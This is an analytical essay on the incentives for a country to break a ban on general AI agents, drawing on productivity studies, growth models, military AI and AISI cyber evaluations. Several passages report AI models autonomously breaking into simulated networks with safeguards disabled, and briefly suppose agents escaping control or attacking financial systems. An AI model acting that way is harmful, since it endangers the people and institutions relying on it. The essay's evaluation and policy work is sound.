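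*AI Agents, Productivity, and Higher-Order Thinking* (Sarkar, 2025) comes closest to measuring the next step. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, had offered suggestions before it made its agent the default way to generate code. After the change, companies using Cursor merged 39% more code changes than the trend in a comparison group predicted. The share of changes they later reversed did not rise noticeably, which suggests that the extra code was not simply worse.

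Taken at face value, these figures count against the shrinking-gap argument, because going from an assistant to an agent added at least as much as going from no AI to an assistant. But the companies in Sarkar's study chose whether to use Cursor, and those that did may have been growing faster anyway. The number of code changes is also a poor measure of value, because an agent may encourage people to split their work into smaller pieces or build features that nobody needs.

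A randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, got a very different result. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 developers working on large projects that they knew well. Their 246 tasks were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, including its agent, with Claude models. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. We should therefore be wary of surveys in which workers estimate how much time agents save them.

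METR then ran a larger trial with newer tools and reported on it in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). This time, AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for developers who had taken part before and by 4% for new recruits. Both estimates are uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. They are probably too low, because many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The trial compared AI with no AI, so it does not separate the value of agents from that of assistants. Some developers had become unwilling to give up AI for even a single task, which suggests a ban would meet resistance if it took away tools they already relied on.

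AI agents are increasingly used to take actions. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 publicly available tools that connect agents to other software, such as a web browser or an email account. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that let an agent change something rose from 27% to 65% of use, while tools that only let it read or analyse information fell to about a third. Much of the change came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a whole browser or computer.

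Stein measured use by counting downloads, which don't show how often an agent used a tool or how closely anyone supervised the agent. For example, an agent that asks permission before every edit still needs an editing tool. Tools for software development also made up 90% of downloads, so the figures are weak evidence of how lawyers, doctors or civil servants divide their work with AI.

A larger problem with all this evidence is that it compares two ways of using the same technology, since today's assistants and agents run on the same general models, while a ban could change the technology itself. If a ban stopped companies from training better general models, lawful assistants would fall behind what a defector could build, and the value gap would be larger than in these studies. If it left the models alone and forbade only long, independent work, companies would shift effort from agents to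 better assistants, and the gap might be smaller.

The agents in these studies also fall short of the general agents that a ban would forbid, because programmers gave them instructions and usually reviewed the code before using it. Sarkar's 39% therefore reflects the removal of only some human steps, and by Amdahl's law removing the rest could be worth much more. But Aguirre's rule might allow an agent that works only on one company's software, in which case people who kept to the ban would still get much of that 39%.

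### Earning money for one owner

Even if tools served the productive economy as well as agents, a general agent could still be worth a great deal to its owner, who could tell it to make as much money as possible and leave it to work out how. Someone with only tools has to spot the opportunities, choose the right tool for each and find staff to do whatever the tools cannot. Drexler argues that society has little use for general agents, but also warns that people may build agents to pursue open-ended goals such as making money, and that such agents would be particularly difficult to deal with.

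The agent would earn some of its income from useful work, but it could also take money from other people by outbidding them, bargaining harder, finding loopholes in contracts or exploiting their mistakes in financial markets. Better tools for producing goods do not necessarily reduce these gains, and may increase them because a richer economy has more money to take.

An invented example shows how better tools can reduce society's loss from the ban while increasing a defector's gain from breaking it. Suppose an economy produces 100, and general agents could raise output by 10. A defector can keep only a tenth of that extra output, because customers and suppliers get the rest, but it can also take 1% of the economy's output from other people. Its private gain is 1 + 1, or 2. Now suppose that better tools raise output to 300 and shrink the extra output from general agents to 3. If the defector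 can still keep a tenth of the extra output and take 1% of the economy's output, its private gain is 0.3 + 3, or 3.3. Society's loss from the ban has fallen by 70%, while the defector's gain from breaking it has risen by 65%.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect people to want AI agents that act for them in markets, because searching, haggling and drawing up contracts take so much time. An agent can ask hundreds of suppliers for quotes, keep going after repeated failures and spend months watching for a better offer. This can make it worthwhile to pursue deals that nobody would otherwise have looked for.

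Tools can provide some of this value without acting on their own. Shahidi and colleagues cite a study in which algorithmic help with writing job applications raised applicants' chances of being hired, and another in which job seekers sometimes got better results when an AI interviewed them. The AI interviewer takes over a whole task rather than assisting a person, but neither tool needs to be general, so a ban that allowed narrow agents would let people use both.

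The private gain from an agent also depends on how many other people have one. Shahidi and colleagues point out that AI has made applying for jobs so easy that many employers now receive several times as many applications as before. Each applicant has a good reason to use AI, but when everyone does, nobody gains much of an advantage and employers have more to read. A ban would prevent most of a defector's rivals from using the same kind of agent, so the defector's advantage could last for as long as it kept its agent and others kept to the ban.

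Mathematicians already worry about a milder version of this. Constantin reports that an advisory group hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton asked AI companies to stop testing hard problems on private models. The group feared a "two-tier system" in which the companies got ahead of everyone else. A company can sell ordinary access to such a model, but it can use the model to get ahead of other researchers only while they don't have access.

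Lawful tools would also compete away some of a defector's private gains. Narrow trading systems already look for mispriced shares, so a general agent would find fewer easy profits as they improved. People could also use lawful assistants to compare prices, check contracts and recognise scams. The private value of a general agent should therefore shrink fastest in markets where both sides rely mostly on narrow tools. It should last longest where its owner would otherwise need many skilled people, who would have to learn the plan and might refuse to carry it out.

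## What growth models say about the gap over time

A defector needs to know when the gains from general AI would arrive as well as how large they would be, because it must pay for the attempt and risk punishment at the start. Growth models can be used to estimate both roughly by simulating whole economies over decades. They suit a government's decision better than a firm's, since a firm that automated its own work could profit long before national output changed.

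### The RAND model step by step

Sytsma simulates two economies that are identical in 2025 and differ afterwards only in what AI may do. In Tool World, people do all the work of producing goods and services, and output in a given year is:

Y = C^0.35 × (A × N)^0.65

C is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, N is the number of human workers, and A is the level of technology, which determines how much each worker can do. The exponents mean that 1% more capital raises output by about 0.35%, and 1% more workers raise it by about 0.65%. AI tools help only by speeding up the research that raises A, so they do not appear in the equation.

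In Agent World, AI agents join the workforce:

Y = C^0.35 × [A × (N + wX)]^0.65

X is the number of agents, and w is the number of human workers that each agent can replace, between one and ten. The formula adds agents to people, so in the model an agent can do any job, and no step that needs a human delays the others. If w were one and there were nine agents for every worker, output would be about 4.5 times as high, even before the country built any more capital.

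The number of agents depends on computing hardware. Each year the economy invests between 0.3% and 10% of its output in hardware, whose price falls by 15% a year. In Sytsma's range, one full-time agent needs between 100 and 100,000 petaFLOP-days of computing. (A petaFLOP-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day.) From a "takeoff" date between 2026 and 2030, cheaper hardware also increases the number of agents that each unit of hardware supports. In the most favourable case, halving the price doubles that number. The same money also buys twice as much hardware, so it pays for four times as many agents.

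Research follows a third equation:

yearly increase in A = λ × R × A^φ

R is the amount of research effort, λ is a constant that makes the model match recent growth, and φ is about 0.45. Because φ is less than one, a given number of researchers improves technology by a smaller percentage as knowledge accumulates. In Tool World, R is the number of human researchers multiplied by between 1.1 and 1.9 to account for the help they get from AI. In Agent World, R is the number of human researchers plus the number of agent researchers, with each agent counted as between one and 20 people.

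The agents create a feedback loop because higher output pays for more hardware, which runs more agents, which produce more goods and ideas. Tool World has no such loop because the economy cannot buy more people the way it buys hardware.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the right values for most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The table gives the results for 2025 to 2045.

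| Economy | Mean yearly growth | Median yearly growth | Mean output in 2045, relative to Tool World |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.97 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.55 |

The last figure is well above the typical result. An economy that grows at 4.6% a year for 20 years ends up about 1.65 times as large as one that grows at 2.0%, which is roughly what happens in a typical run. The mean is more than twice as high because output explodes in a few runs, ending up thousands of times larger in the most extreme. A government that expected the typical result would predict a gain of about two-thirds of its economy after two decades, while one that gambled on the extreme runs would hope for much more.

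In most runs, Agent World pulls clearly ahead only after 10 to 15 years. Tool World stays ahead in about 2% of runs, where agents are inefficient and hardware is scarce. That result arises partly because the research equation gives human researchers in Agent World no boost from tools, although a real country with agents could keep its tools as well.

The size of the gap depends mainly on how many agents the economy can run on its hardware and how much it invests in hardware. Large gains also seem to require agents to take over nearly all research. In model runs where agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, growth is only slightly faster than in Tool World. Where their share exceeds 90%, growth is much faster by 2045, but Sytsma gives the difference as more than 15 percentage points a year in the introduction, at least 25 in the summary and more than 30 in the detailed results.

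This threshold may not protect a ban, even though a small secret project could not supply 90% of a country's researchers. The runs with the highest shares are also those in which hardware supports the most agents, and those agents raise output directly as well as through research. The comparison therefore does not isolate what a country would gain by increasing the share from 50% to 90%. It does suggest that a handful of hidden agents would barely affect national output.

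Sytsma also estimates the value of reaching takeoff one year earlier. At a discount rate of 8%, the median is 60% of a year's GDP, ranging from 20% at the 5th percentile to 380% at the 95th. The method moves the whole path of output forward by a year, so it also counts ordinary growth. The same formula gives about 20% for an economy growing at a steady 2%, so around a third of the median does not come from agents.

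### Why tools cannot catch up in this model

Tools add only 3% to output by 2045, so almost all of the estimated gap comes from agents. But this follows largely from how the model treats tools. In each run, the boost that tools give researchers is set in 2025 and never grows. The price of computing falls by 96% over the following 20 years, but only agents benefit. The model therefore can't be used to test whether the value gap shrinks as permitted tools improve.

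Tool World also leaves out most of what people use tools for. Programmers who finish more tasks with a coding assistant are producing software rather than new knowledge, and Tool World does not count this gain. It also omits narrow systems that replace workers, such as driverless taxis, so a ban that permitted them would give up less than Sytsma estimates.

Other assumptions in Sytsma's model favour agents. The model treats them as perfect substitutes for people, even in physical work, but limits their number only by computing hardware, so any robots they need are in effect free. It also assumes that agents are safe, which amounts to setting r, the chance of losing control, to zero. Sytsma acknowledges this and presents the results as an upper bound on the benefits.

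The model contains only one economy at a time, so it has no trade, no theft of technology and no war. A real defector might lose export markets, or its neighbours might quickly copy what its agents invented. It might also gain from being the only country with agents, but comparing two isolated economies cannot measure that gain.

### A gap that opens much later

In Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model, by contrast, automation speeds up growth only very slowly, because the tasks still done by people limit total output. The model sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3, and machines take over a task when they can do it more cheaply than people. Ideas make machines better, which leads to more automation, higher output and more spending on research, which in turn produces more ideas.

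A simple calculation shows how strong that effect is. Suppose machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share a of the economy's costs, and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by:

(1/(1 − a))^(σ/(1 − σ))

With σ at 0.3, perfectly automating software, which is about 2% of US output, would raise GDP by less than 1%. If mental work is a third of the economy, perfectly automating all of it would raise GDP by about 19%. Perfectly automating 95% of the economy would multiply output by 3.6, and automating the last 5% as well would remove the limit on output. Lawful tools could therefore bring a very large gain and still leave an even larger one for whoever automated the rest.

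Jones and Tonetti simulate one future in which machines eventually do everything, including those last tasks, and another in which 3% of tasks stay human forever because machines never become good enough at them. A ban that allowed narrow automation but reserved a few tasks for people would have much the same effect on output as the second future, so the difference between the two futures roughly measures the value gap under a permissive ban.

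If automation continues at its historical pace, the two futures are indistinguishable for about 75 years. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a set of slides from January, give figures for an earlier calibration that run further into the future:

| Measure | 2040 | 2060 | Around 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output relative to steady growth at the initial rate | 1.04 | 1.19 | 2.45 |
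| Output with full automation relative to output with some permanently human tasks | About 1 | About 1 | About 1 |

The paths clearly separate only some decades after 2100. Output then reaches 52 times the steady-growth trend with full automation and about eight times the trend if some tasks stay human, a nearly sevenfold difference. A defector that broke the ban today to automate those last tasks would gain almost nothing for three generations, and the large gains would come only after that.

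Later versions put output in 2060 at 13% or 15% above the trend, instead of 19%. In January's calibration, growth eventually explodes even if the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, whereas in March's, growth in that case levels off at 19% a year. Since the figures for 2060 are still close, the slow start seems less sensitive to the assumptions than the eventual outcome is.

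A faster simulation assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. In the version Jones presented in May 2026, output is 1.5 times the trend by 2030, 3.2 times by 2040 and 23.5 times by 2050. In the March version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth jumping immediately to more than 4% a year. That did not happen, so its dates are better read as years after such a jump. Even so, the gap between full and partial automation opens within about 40 years instead of 75, and a permissive ban would become extremely costly soon afterwards.

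### The cost of a fixed line

The gap would open much sooner if a ban stopped machines from taking on any new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but had never given machines new tasks, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost. If the same rule had applied from 1987, car manufacturing would have lost at least 57% of its productivity growth and the computer industry at least 20%.

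Here the growing cost of keeping human steps appears in historical data rather than in an invented example.

However, the data are weak. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge what fraction of each was automated in different years. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, machines' estimated rate of improvement across private business exceeds people's by only 0.1 percentage points a year, rather than 3.6. That would remove most of the argument for a growing loss.

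A defector could gain a large lead over countries that kept to a strict ban even if AI never raised the defector's growth much above 2% a year. US income per person has grown at about that rate for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, antibiotics and computers. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) points out that the economy may have needed all of these inventions just to keep growing at that rate. A country that had banned electricity might therefore have fallen far behind its neighbours even if their growth had never sped up.

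The two models therefore differ on when the gap appears partly because they resemble different bans. In Sytsma's Tool World, AI never takes over a worker's task, so the gap appears within 15 years. In Jones and Tonetti's future with permanent human tasks, machines may take over all but the last 3% of tasks, so the gap takes generations to appear. A government wanting to make defection unattractive for as long as possible would have good reason to allow narrow automation.

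### How fast general AI would remove the weak links

Critics reply that past automation is a poor guide because earlier machines could each do only a few things. Coey (2026) notes in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that research in Jones and Tonetti's model improves machines at every task in the same proportion. Real companies would concentrate on the tasks that slowed production, because those would be the most profitable to automate. The model also has no digital workers that a country can accumulate, and no way for AI research to speed up AI in particular.

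These objections have different implications for a ban. Developers of lawful tools would also concentrate on bottlenecks, which would raise output on both sides and might leave a defector with fewer weak links to remove. Digital workers and self-improving AI are much closer to what a ban would forbid, so if they matter as much as Coey suspects, the gap would open sooner than in Jones and Tonetti's model. Coey concedes that it is much easier to suggest such changes than to build a model that includes them.

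Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts robots that match a typical person at general labour by around 2030. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some jobs for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these jobs that growth requires, and forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Growth reaches 13% a year in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario.

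At those growth rates, discounting would hardly matter. If a country grew at 30% a year while its rivals grew at 3%, its economy would grow tenfold relative to theirs in a decade.

The argument is strongest for mental work. Jones and Tonetti's industry data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show whether the recent results in mathematics and software mark a break with the past. For physical work, Bayesian Investor relies on the claims that robot software now needs mainly more data and computing, and that the remaining hardware problems are ordinary engineering. That may be right, but even with a working design, a defector would have to build hundreds of millions of robots and the power stations to run them, probably while under sanctions.

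Bayesian Investor also expects other weak links, such as energy, to limit growth once human labour no longer does. Breaking the ban would not directly remove those limits, although agents might help build power stations faster. The gap would then open early, as the critics say, but grow more slowly than it would in a model without those limits.

### A distant gap and a short horizon

A government that cares mainly about the next few years has little reason to break a ban to get output that arrives in 15 years. At a discount rate of 8%, a benefit 15 years away is worth 32% of its full value today. If a ruler also has a one-in-ten chance of losing power each year, and cares only about benefits that arrive while still in office, the value falls to 6.5%.

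Sytsma calculates how valuable the other benefits of Tool World, such as safety, would have to be to make up for its lower output, and the result depends heavily on the time horizon. Over the years to 2045, they would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times GDP in 2025. The lower figure is for a planner who strongly dislikes risk and so gives little weight to the few runs in which output explodes. Including the years after 2045 raises the range to between 2.4 and 7.7 times 2025 GDP. At least half of the economic case for agents therefore comes from output after 2045, even with future output discounted at 8% a year.

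Discounting can also make defection more attractive, because it shrinks later losses as well as later gains. Without discounting, the payoff formula gives 43 for a value gap G of 100, a chance of success s of 0.8, a chance of losing control r of 0.1, a loss L of 200, a penalty P of 40 and a cost K of 5. If the gains arrive in 15 years and everything else happens immediately, an 8% discount rate lowers the payoff to about -6. But if any loss of control would also happen 15 years from now, the payoff is about 5, and an impatient ruler would still be tempted to defect and leave the worst of the danger to somebody else.

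The harm from AI may come before the benefits. Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits, because nearly all of them have to be strengthened before growth takes off, but may bring the risks forward, because breaking just one can do great damage. An agent that attacked the financial system could hurt the country that built it in less than 15 years. On this view, the economic case for defection is even weaker over a short horizon.

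A government could try to get the gains sooner by borrowing against future growth. But lenders would want a reason to expect that growth, and a secret defector could not tell them about its agents. An open defector could explain this to lenders, but they might no longer be willing to lend to it.

Economic output also leaves out the medical benefits that an impatient ruler might want most. Conversable Economist suggests that better health could matter more than growth, and that AI research might give the average person alive today several more decades of healthy life. A ruler who broke the ban for those extra years would hardly care if the economy took a generation to respond.

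A government's short horizon discourages it from breaking a ban only while the gains take a long time to arrive. Part of the delay in Sytsma's model comes from the price of computing, which falls to about 9% of its 2025 level by 2040. If a ban let chips keep getting cheaper, a government that defected in 2040 could afford a large workforce of agents much sooner after starting than one that defected in 2025. Successive governments might each decide that the gains were too far away, until one could expect them before the next election.

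## Military value and the value of being first

A government might have to wait ten years or more for general AI to make its country much richer. Military gains could come sooner, because an army can use a better weapon before the rest of the economy has changed. Governments also value economic growth as an absolute gain, worth having whatever other countries do, but military strength as a relative one. If a country's missiles and its rival's both improve by 20%, neither country is any safer.

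A simple formula for the outcome of a contest shows the difference:

chance of winning = A^m / (A^m + B^m)

A and B are the strengths of the two sides, and m measures how reliably the stronger side wins. Two equally strong sides each have a 50% chance of winning, even if both become ten times stronger. If only one side becomes 20% stronger, its chance rises to 55% when m is 1 and to 81% when m is 8. When m is 8, the 20% advantage is therefore worth nearly a third of the value of what they are fighting over.

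A ban makes the military edge from a general agent more tempting, because rivals that keep to the ban cannot match it. Any advantage from lawful tools lasts only until rivals catch up, since every country may build them. The military value of a general agent depends on how much it adds to what good tools already provide.

### What narrow systems already do in war

Some of the best figures on the military value of AI tools come from the war in Ukraine. Pilots steer small attack drones by video link, and many drones miss because of jamming or pilot error. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that letting software navigate without constant human control raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Units can then often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. With recognition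 software, drones can identify targets from about a kilometre away, up from 300 metres. Soldiers can learn to fly the new drones in a day or less.

CSIS relied on interviews with officers and manufacturers, who have reasons to give favorable figures. But the figures are at least consistent with each other, since a success rate of 10–20% means five to ten drones per hit on average, and 70–80% means fewer than two.

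The software uses small models that run on cheap chips, so both Aguirre's rule and the MIRI draft's compute limits would probably allow it. A ban on all actions by AI would prohibit it, and a defector could then multiply its hit rate several times by breaking the ban, without building anything close to general AI. Even this narrow technology could still spread much further. In 2024, Ukraine built nearly two million drones and began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones.

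AI also helps commanders choose targets. The US military's Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes this as ten times what was possible before Maven. The comparison is rough, since the number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are ready.

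The pace later fell to between 300 and 500 targets a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. If Maven could still produce targets at its first-day rate, something else was limiting the campaign, perhaps the supply of weapons or of targets worth hitting. In that case, a general agent that chose targets faster would have added little. Choosing targets faster would not have prevented mistakes either. The first day's targets included a school in a former military building, and critics blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian deaths.

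Missile defence has long depended on narrow automation. Israel's Iron Dome, for example, predicts where each rocket will land and ignores those heading for open ground. The calculation has to be fast and accurate, but it doesn't require understanding the wider war.

Permitted tools can already do much of the finding and hitting of targets, at least under the more permissive bans, but they are less effective at keeping one side ahead. Since at least mid-2023, Russia and Ukraine have both been working on drones that can recognise what their cameras show, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes Russia's efforts to develop the technology at home. CSIS reports that Ukraine's adversaries can copy its hardware designs within weeks, although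 encryption makes the software harder to copy.

### What a general agent might add

When a rival can copy new hardware this quickly, the side that adapts faster has an advantage. Recognition software needs constant updates as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys. For each update, people have to notice the change, collect new footage, retrain the model, test it and send it to the front. Narrow tools can speed up each step, but a general agent could run the whole cycle without waiting for people to pass work from one step to the next.

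Planning and logistics involve similar handovers. If a bridge is destroyed, staff officers may have to reroute fuel, delay an attack and move air defences, and each change affects the others. A general agent could revise all the plans together, although trucks would still need time to drive a longer route. In weapons research, the October mathematics results suggest that an agent could do theoretical work very quickly, but engineers would still have to build and test the weapon.

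Cyber operations have fewer physical delays, and the evidence there is much stronger. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

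AISI then built harder networks. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models have now broken into the hardest, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the time and cost:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
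|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network to hold out for much longer.

Real attacks would be harder in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. In tests by the security company Irregular, described in its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of hard challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category.

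Even so, models went from sometimes defeating a weak network to reliably defeating a well-protected one within a year. AISI had raised its estimate of the pace before either result. It measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

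The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI believes much of the models' skill at cyber attacks is a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, a ban that stopped general models from improving would also hold back lawful cyber tools and assistants. A ban that only stopped models from acting alone would leave a smaller gap in skill between lawful and banned systems, but an owner could turn a lawful adviser into an attacker just by letting it act.

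### Tools as defence

Defenders can use better tools too. In August 2026, OpenAI offered vetted security teams a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol to help them prepare for autonomous attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). If defenders find and fix a flaw first, even the most capable attacker can't exploit it.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the network that both Astra models later broke into. Defenders can stop an attack by blocking any essential step, so they may not need a model that can carry out the whole attack. But they do need to find the steps that a stronger model would find, and a tool one generation behind might miss some. Under a ban, every lawful defender could be limited to such a tool while a defector uses a stronger model.

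Rivals also copy cyber capabilities fairly quickly. AISI found that the best openly released models performed about as well as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means the leader can handle tasks roughly two to three times as long. AISI cautions that the shorter lag may not hold for the most recent jumps in ability. A secret defector would not release its model, so its rivals would lose the easiest way to catch up.

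### How an early lead could grow

A small lead in general AI would matter much more if it helped the leader pull further ahead. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a second RAND report, models two groups of countries that both have general AI, with one slightly ahead. Better AI encourages the leader to use more of it. Wider use provides experience that improves the AI further, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Sytsma calls the lead a decisive economic advantage if it keeps growing and the follower can no longer restore the balance in time to matter.

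With plenty of hardware and no further outside help for the leader, two equations capture the core of the model:

yearly change in x = −ax + βz

yearly change in z = ρx − bz

Here x is the gap in technology quality and z is the gap in how widely each side uses AI, both on a logarithmic scale. The rates a and b measure how quickly rivals close the two gaps through copying and catching up. β is the strength of learning from use, and ρ measures how strongly better technology encourages wider use. If a and b are positive, the lead grows when βρ exceeds ab.

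For example, suppose a and b are both 0.2. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the lead eventually shrinks by about 10% a year. If they are both 0.3, it eventually grows by about 10% a year. A lead can therefore grow even while rivals copy the leader. It can grow much faster if a is negative, meaning that better AI directly speeds up the development of even better AI, which is usually called an intelligence explosion.

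A hardware shortage slows the leader at first but can later protect it. Once the leader earns 100 times as much as the follower, 10% of its income spent on hardware each year would be ten times the follower's entire annual income.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with head starts of three months to two years. The follower caught up in about 20% of runs. The leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years in 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the follower caught up.

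These percentages depend on the range of values Sytsma chose, so they should not be read as probabilities. About 96% of the hundredfold gaps involved an intelligence explosion, and Sytsma drew the relevant rate evenly from a range in which five-eighths of the values produce such an explosion. Nobody has measured β or ρ for general AI. Many of the other widening gaps were small, with the leader on average only 30% richer after 20 years. Like Sytsma's Agent World, the model assumes that AI can do all human work and that its owners can control it.

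The results are more useful for showing how hard it is to stop a lead once it has grown. Sytsma tested what happens if the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and supplies once the leader is five times as rich. With an intelligence explosion, medium-strength restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in only 6% of the cases that would otherwise have reached one, compared with 68% without an explosion. Countries that kept to a ban would start from a weaker position than Sytsma's follower, because they would have no general AI unless they abandoned the ban too.

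Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes another way for a lead to grow. As in Agent World, output pays for more AI workers, so growth may speed up as the economy gets bigger. In the simplest version, an economy that starts with output Y₀ has this output after t years:

Y = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Suppose one trading group starts with 60% of world output and grows at 5% a year, while the rest of the world has 40%. With the same k, the rest of the world starts out growing at 3.3% a year. The larger group's share rises to 67% after ten years, 75% after 15 and 92% after 19. Neither side has to attack the other for this to happen, and both keep getting richer in absolute terms.

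Countries that trade with each other grow more as a single economy would, so the leader needs more than half of world output to pull away from the rest. The United States has about a quarter. But Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise could take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

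The leader would also have to stop others from copying its technology, which means refusing profitable sales. This would make it poorer for a while but increase its share of future output. A government might accept that if it wanted dominance, but not if it cared only about living standards. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to protect its technology.

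### Hardware waiting for an agent

Wider use of permitted AI tools would make it easier to deploy a new general agent on a large scale. Sytsma cites figures showing that chip factories take 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and data centres take 1.25 to 5.5 years. A defector with few chips would have to wait for more even after its agent worked. If the country already had many data centres and robots built for permitted tools, the defector could install the agent on them within weeks or months.

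At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per attempt, a million dollars would pay for about 6,000 tries at a cyber attack on networks like AISI's. A country with a large computing industry could run many of these at once, unlike one with only a few suitable chips.

The same growth would give rivals more drones, interceptors and automated security systems. The military advantage from the agent therefore depends on whether its contribution grows faster than the strength both sides get from lawful tools. The invented figures below use the contest formula with m set to 8.

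| Each side's strength with tools | Extra strength from the agent | Defector's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 81% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 81% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 96% |

If the agent always adds the same amount, better tools make the agent almost irrelevant. This could happen in air defence, where having many good interceptors may matter more than clever planning. If the agent makes everything the defector owns 20% more effective, better tools do not change the odds. If the agent uses the new hardware much better than tools can, the temptation to defect grows. Cyber operations seem most likely to fit this case, because an attacker can use spare computing power to make more attempts and needs only one to succeed.

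The terms of the ban can affect which case applies. The MIRI draft keeps large groups of chips under inspection, so a defector would have trouble using them in secret. A government could still seize the data centres on its territory and defect openly. A ban that let private computing grow without monitoring would give a defector more hardware to use before anyone noticed.

### What limits a lead

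Sceptics doubt that any country could stay far enough ahead for long enough. New technology has usually spread. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting methods that others had developed. More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek copied and improved on American training techniques. A country that sells access to its AI also lets rivals train their own models on its answers.

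This argument is weaker against a secret project that sells nothing. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks and spying would decline once AI systems did the research, because no human employees would know the important secrets. The commenter thinks even a small country with a long enough head start could then outgrow everyone else, unless others attacked it or cut off its trade. But a project that kept everything secret would give up the sales and wide use that drive growth in Sytsma's model.

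Physical production is harder to hide or concentrate. No country makes advanced chips alone, and most of the world's factories and workers would be outside any one defector's borders. Forethought expects the leader would get the most from its AI by having it direct production abroad, which would put much of the new machinery, including robots that build more robots, in other countries. The leader could refuse to share, but would then have to rebuild long supply chains at home.

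A group of countries that pulled ahead together would also face a political problem. If 51 equal members of a group of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later outgrow the remaining 25. Members that foresaw this might prefer a rule against anyone trying to pull ahead, although a shared ideology or a binding agreement could reassure them.

Nuclear weapons limit what even a very large lead can achieve, because a rival needs only a few surviving warheads to do terrible damage. If an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each of a rival's 200 warheads, it has only a 13% chance of destroying them all. If the chance for each warhead is 99.9%, the chance of destroying them all rises to 82%. General AI might help an attacker find hidden submarines or disable command systems, but the attack would have to work almost perfectly, and nobody could safely test it in advance.

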